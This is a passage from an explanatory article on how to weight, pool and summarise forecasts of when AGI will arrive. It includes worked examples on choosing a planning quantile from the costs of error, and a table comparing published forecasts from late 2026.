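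An invented example shows how much the choice of weights matters. Suppose the average estimated chance of AGI by 2040 is 80% among five company leaders, 60% among 50 safety researchers, 45% among 200 forecasters and 35% among 1,500 academics.

| Weighting | Pooled chance of AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|
| One vote per person | 37% |
| One vote for each of the four groups | 55% |
| Leaders and safety researchers share one vote | 50% |
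| The same, but forecasters count double | 49% |
| The same, but academics count double | 46% |
| The same, but leaders and safety researchers count double | 55% |

Counting leaders and safety researchers as separate groups has the same effect as doubling their shared vote. The choice of groups can therefore matter as much as the explicit weights, and a report should state both beside the result. Here it should give 50% as the main figure and 46–55% as the range under modest changes in weighting. It should also mention the 37% from a headcount, so that readers who see that figure elsewhere know it comes mostly from the 1,500 academics.

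## Which summary should a reader or planner use?

Weights and pooling rules produce a probability curve, but someone still has to decide which points on it to use. A newspaper reader may want to know what forecasters typically expect, while a ministry must have safeguards ready in time, so they can need different dates even if they accept the same curve.

### Matching the date to the cost of being wrong

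Each common summary is the best choice under some way of penalising errors. If T is the arrival year and x is the summary year, the mean minimises the expected squared error, E[(T − x)²], and the median minimises the expected absolute error, E|T − x|. The table treats the seven invented forecasts from earlier, ranging from 2027 to 2100, as equally likely outcomes.

| Date chosen | Average error | Square root of average squared error | Largest error |
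|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2035 | 16.4 years | 26.8 years | 65 years |
| Mean, 2046.3 | 19.3 years | 24.3 years | 53.7 years |
| Midpoint, 2063.5 | 27.6 years | 29.8 years | 36.5 years |

The midpoint minimises the largest possible error. The mean minimises squared error, which counts a miss of 20 years as four times as bad as a miss of 10, so the forecast of 2100 has a large effect on the mean. Few decisions about AGI involve harm that grows with the square of the error.

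All three measures also treat early and late errors alike, and planners rarely can. Suppose an organisation will be ready for AGI in year x. Each year that AGI exists before then costs it u, and each year that it is ready before AGI arrives costs it e. The expected cost is

C(x) = u × E[max(x − T, 0)] + e × E[max(T − x, 0)]

Moving the date one year later adds a year of being unprepared if AGI has already arrived, which has probability F(x). Otherwise it saves a year of premature readiness. The rate of change is therefore

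C′(x) = u × F(x) − e × [1 − F(x)]

and the cost is lowest where this equals zero:

F(x) = e ÷ (u + e)

If the two costs are equal, F(x) is 1/2 and the organisation should plan for the median. If a year of being unprepared costs nine times as much as a year of preparing too early, F(x) is 1/10 and it should plan for the 10% date. A company that would close its training programme once AI could do the work might lose three times as much by closing it a year too early as by closing it a year too late. In that case it should plan for the 75% date, which is later than the median.

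The rule uses only the probability of arrival by year x, so it works even when the mean wait is infinite. It also handles "never", which counts towards 1 − F(x). If a forecaster gives "never" a 30% chance, the curve doesn't reach 75%, so the company should keep its programme open.

The choice of pooling rule can greatly change a low quantile. The fast and slow forecasters from the earlier example have constant hazard rates and median waits of 5 and 50 years, so they reach 10% probability after about 0.8 and 7.6 years. Quantile averaging puts the pooled 10% date halfway between these, at 4.2 years. The linear pool reaches 10% after only 1.4 years, when the fast forecaster gives 18% and the slow one 2%. The geometric mean of odds reaches 10% after 2.3 years.

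The next table shows the expected loss for several readiness dates if the linear pool is right and each year of being unprepared is nine times as bad as each year of being ready early. One unit is the loss from being ready one year early.

| Ready after | Reason for the date | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | Prepare at once | 39.7 |
| 1.4 years | 10% date, linear pool | 39.0 |
| 4.2 years | 10% date, quantile average | 41.2 |
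| 13 years | Median, linear pool | 67.1 |
| 39.7 years | Mean | 208 |

Planning for the mean costs more than five times as much as planning for the 10% date. Preparing at once costs only slightly more than the best plan, so an organisation with these costs doesn't need to settle whether its 10% date is one year away or two. It also has to allow for the time that preparation takes. If safeguards need three years to build and the 10% date is 1.4 years away, work should start immediately, and even then the safeguards will be finished 1.6 years after that date.

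The calculation is different when the cost is a single large loss rather than one that grows with time. Suppose an unprepared organisation loses K on the day AGI arrives, and staying ready costs e a year. Staying ready is then worth the money in any year when the hazard rate exceeds e ÷ K. The linear pool of the fast and slow forecasters starts with a hazard rate of 7.6% a year, so at first staying ready is worth the money if the loss is more than about 13 times the annual cost.

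Other decisions depend on what happens by a known year. A student about to start a six-year degree needs the probability that AI will do the work the degree trains them for before they graduate, and an average of forecast dates doesn't give that probability.

### Eight forecasts at the end of 2026

Forecasters seldom publish a full probability distribution, so the quantile a planner needs may not be available. The table lists eight forecasts that were current in December 2026 and includes only published figures. The dates from AI Impacts' survey (ESPAI) come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and those from the LEAP panel come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it. 80,000 Hours reported the Metaculus figures, and Dilmegani reported those of the forecasting team Samotsvety. The AI Futures Project's forecast comes from its November update, and thezvi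 quotes Eli Lifland's own median.

| Forecast | Made | Event | Condition | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, tasks | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply (HLMI) | Science continues undisrupted | 50% by 2042 |
| ESPAI, occupations | December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply (FAOL) | None stated | 50% by 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
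| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as LEAP experts | It happens before 2100 | 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI under the site's criteria | None reported | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Samotsvety | January 2026 | AGI, definition not reported | None reported | 10% in 2026, 50% by 2041, 90% by 2164 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks (TED-AI) | No deliberate slowdown, at least for the step before it | 35–65% before 2028 |
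| Eli Lifland | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 50% in 2027 |

TED-AI stands for "top-expert-dominating AI". The project's authors jointly gave 35–65% as a range of probabilities for one deadline, not a range of arrival dates.

The event column needs as much checking as the dates. In its main text, the Forecasting Research Institute sets the bar for AGI at the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote gives a stricter standard of top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Some of Metaculus's AGI criteria include robotics, as Sarma and colleagues mention, while LEAP excludes physical work.

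Several well-known opinions can't go in the table. Epoch AI describes Ege Erdil as arguing for multi-decade timelines but doesn't give a quantile. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, calls that outcome unlikely but gives no percentage. The Cybernews poll that Playtech reported sorted researchers into brackets, including 3.9% who thought AGI impossible, so its figures are shares of people rather than probabilities for any year.

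Leaving out Erdil and Tadepalli skews the table towards early dates, because both are sceptical about a rapid arrival. Inventing a median for them would be worse, but the text beside the table should mention them.

### Working through the table

The table covers at least three different events. Lifland's 2027 is for AI research alone. TED-AI and LEAP's AGI cover most or all skilled cognitive work, and the ESPAI milestones also include physical work. Metaculus and Samotsvety stay separate until someone has matched their definitions to one of these events.

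Forecasters disagree about how closely the milestones will follow one another. thezvi expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to AI that can do everything else, because it can build its own successors. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines usually dispute this step. They expect AI to need data from fields outside AI research, which may take a long time to collect. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research therefore shouldn't move their TED-AI dates much. Averaging SAR and TED-AI dates would hide this disagreement.

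Definitions don't explain every difference in the table. LEAP's AGI should come before HLMI, because it excludes physical work and sets a lower bar on performance and cost. Yet LEAP's experts gave it a 50% date of 2050, later than the 2042 date for HLMI, even though their forecast assumed that it arrives this century. Some of the delay may come from requiring most of the panel to agree. The rest presumably comes from who answered and how each survey asked its question. ESPAI sent 19,874 invitations and had 1,580 respondents, with a response rate of about 10%, according to Portfolio.

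Keeping only the latest forecast removes the AI Futures Project's earlier dates. Less than three months after Lifland and colleagues reported feeling more confident, Lifland's median for SAR had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The old date no longer belongs in a pool, but a reader should know how soon the new one replaced it, because such a large change so soon suggests that the forecasters' uncertainty was wider than they thought.

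The November forecasts also rely on much of the same evidence, since METR's report on Anthropic prompted many people to revise their dates at once. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, which then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Most people who changed their forecasts because of the report couldn't check the data behind it.

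Several methods in one update can also rely on the same evidence. A handful of simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues put SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028, and a filtered version of their main model gave a median of February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the methods start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's accounts of its own work. If those sources overstate the acceleration, most of the dates are too early.

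Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from other companies, OpenAI and Google, to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research work than benchmarks imply. The length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's benchmark would predict. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company hasn't released comparable detail. The two bodies of evidence therefore come mostly from different companies, and neither refutes the other.

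The AI Futures Project should therefore get one vote, which includes Lifland's personal median. Lifland is also a leader of Samotsvety, so three of the eight rows include his opinion.

A forecast's probability also depends on its conditions. If we remove LEAP's condition, using the same approximation as before, the experts' chance by 2050 falls to about 40%, and the superforecasters' chance by 2047 is about the same.

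The AI Futures Project gives no probability of a slowdown, so the no-slowdown condition can't be removed from its forecast in the same way. Suppose SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that rules it out. The unconditional chance is then 0.75 × 60% = 45%, so a forecaster with the same technical views could call SAR in 2027 likely or unlikely, depending on whether the forecast assumes no slowdown.

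That leaves very little to pool. LEAP's experts and superforecasters answered the same question at the same time under the same condition, but only the experts have published 25% and 75% dates. The two groups' medians, 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, still limit where the median of a linear pool can fall. By 2047 the superforecasters' probability is 50% and the experts' is no higher, so the pooled probability is at most 50%. By 2050 the experts' probability is 50% and the superforecasters' is no lower, so the pooled probability is at least 50%. The pooled median therefore lies between 2047 and 2050 whatever weights the analyst chooses, without any need to guess the missing quantiles.

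No other pooled number is justified. A summary of the table should instead keep its parts separate:

- For automating AI research, the AI Futures Project expects SAR in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown, while thezvi puts the chance below 50%, though not far below.
- For skilled non-physical work, LEAP's experts give roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance before 2028 to an even more capable system.
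- For all work, AI researchers asked in December 2024 gave even odds by 2042 when the question was about tasks and by 2098 when it was about occupations.
- For AGI under other definitions, Metaculus gave even odds by 2033 and Samotsvety by 2041.

A planner with nine-to-one costs can still act despite the spread between these forecasts, because planning for the 10% date mostly means deciding whether to start now or fairly soon. Planning for the median would mean choosing between the sources. Samotsvety's forecast had already reached 10% in 2026. Metaculus gave 25% by 2029, so its 10% date can't be later than that, and the AI Futures Project's can't be later than 2027. In the 2023 ESPAI round, Grace and colleagues reported a 10% date of 2027 for HLMI. LEAP's experts are the main exception among the forecasts of AGI, since their figures show only that the chance passes 10% at some point before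 2039.

### Reversing one choice at a time

An analyst can test the summary by undoing each step while leaving the others in place.

| Step | Result with the step | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the events | No single date | 2042, the median of all seven 50% dates |
| Keep the latest forecast | 2027 for Lifland's SAR median | 2028 or 2029, averaging his last two medians |
| Group dependent sources | On SAR in 2027, one group above 50% and one below | Six people above 50% and one below |
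| Mark conditions | About 2057 for LEAP experts' even odds | 2050 |
| Pool only comparable forecasts | Between 2047 and 2050 for LEAP, if AGI arrives this century | 2044, the median after adding Metaculus and Samotsvety |

Combining dates for different events does the most harm because the result looks credible. The seven dates include one for automating AI research and another for automating every occupation. Their median, 2042, happens to match the ESPAI date for HLMI, so a reader might mistake it for confirmation of the survey. Their mean is about 2048, and the midpoint of their range is 2062.5. Leaving out only the occupations date moves the mean to 2040.

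Grouping forecasters by team changes the apparent consensus more than it changes any date. The November update had six authors, all of whom expected SAR in 2027. They look like a large majority against thezvi if each is counted separately, but like one side of an open disagreement if they are counted as one team, since they share a model and a main source.

### What to print

Adamczewski advises writers not to reduce survey results to the year with a 50% chance. For the 2023 ESPAI data, he suggests giving the years when his pooled curve reaches 20% and 80%, which are 2048 and 2103, along with the range of individual opinion at each date. For 2103, the middle half of respondents ranged from a 25% to a 100% chance. He is more confident about showing this range than about his three other changes to the survey's analysis.

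In this advice, the dates show how uncertain the pooled forecast is, and the range shows how far people disagree. The same two dates could come from a group that agrees perfectly on an uncertain forecast or from one split into two camps that are each nearly sure. Adamczewski also admits that he is simplifying when he refers to what the median expert thinks about 2048 and 2103, since nobody answered a question about those years.

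When space is short, he would write that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This is better than a median alone, but it leaves out the probabilities. The interval holds 60% of the probability on his curve, and a reader might well take "most likely" to mean more than that. It also excludes the 20% probability of a date before 2048, which a planner with nine-to-one costs needs most. For that planner, the 10% date should replace the 20% date wherever the source has published one.

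In their report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios, and warn planners against optimising around a single estimate. They suggest choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially where preparation is lacking. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and they could prepare for an early arrival of AGI in the same way.

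It also recommends deciding in advance what would change the plan. If AI systems can independently complete software projects that take several weeks, or substantially automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far off. Different policies can wait for different signals. Governments might adjust workforce policy when they see jobs disappear, but spending on innovation should continue whatever the timeline.

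A plan with triggers suits a field in which one report can move a team's median forecast by three years, because the plan changes when AI reaches a stated capability and not automatically with each new blog post about timelines. If Naam is right that benchmarks overstate how well AI does real work, a trigger based on a benchmark score would go off too early, so performance on actual projects is the safer test.

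Scenarios can't replace probabilities altogether. A ministry with money for two of five contingency plans has to judge which scenarios are more likely as well as which would do more harm, and the cost rule above makes that judgement explicit. Sarma and colleagues accept that forecasts are one input among several, and that two decision-makers with the same forecast may reasonably act differently because they face different consequences. Adamczewski's format is better for telling readers what forecasters believe, and RAND's is better for deciding how to respond. A planning document can use both, with published quantiles to indicate how much weight each scenario deserves and triggers for reviewing the plan.

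An update should use the same statistic as the last edition. Newspapers including The Guardian and The Washington Post compared the *AI 2027* team's old most likely years with its new medians, according to a summary of the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The comparison made the forecasters' change of mind look bigger than it was.

### If there is room for only one number

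Editors may object that nobody will remember three quantiles and a range of opinion, and that if the writer doesn't pick a number, someone else will pick a worse one. They have a point, because a headline has room for only one figure, and the 2042 figure that comes from mixing events is easy to calculate and sounds authoritative.

But one number need not be a bare date. This sentence has one probability and one deadline:

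"In spring 2026, the typical expert on one forecasting panel saw roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050."

This summary includes who made the forecast and when, and the 40% allows for the possibility that AGI never arrives. The text below it should define AGI and explain that the panel itself would have to recognise it. "Experts expect AGI in 2050" is about a quarter as long, but presents a conditional median as a prediction.

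A writer who wants to convey the disagreement can write: "Forecasters give advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by dates that range from 2027 to 2098, partly because they define it differently." For a planner who considers preparing too late nine times as bad as preparing too early, this sentence is more useful: "Several forecasts give AGI at least a 10% chance by 2029."
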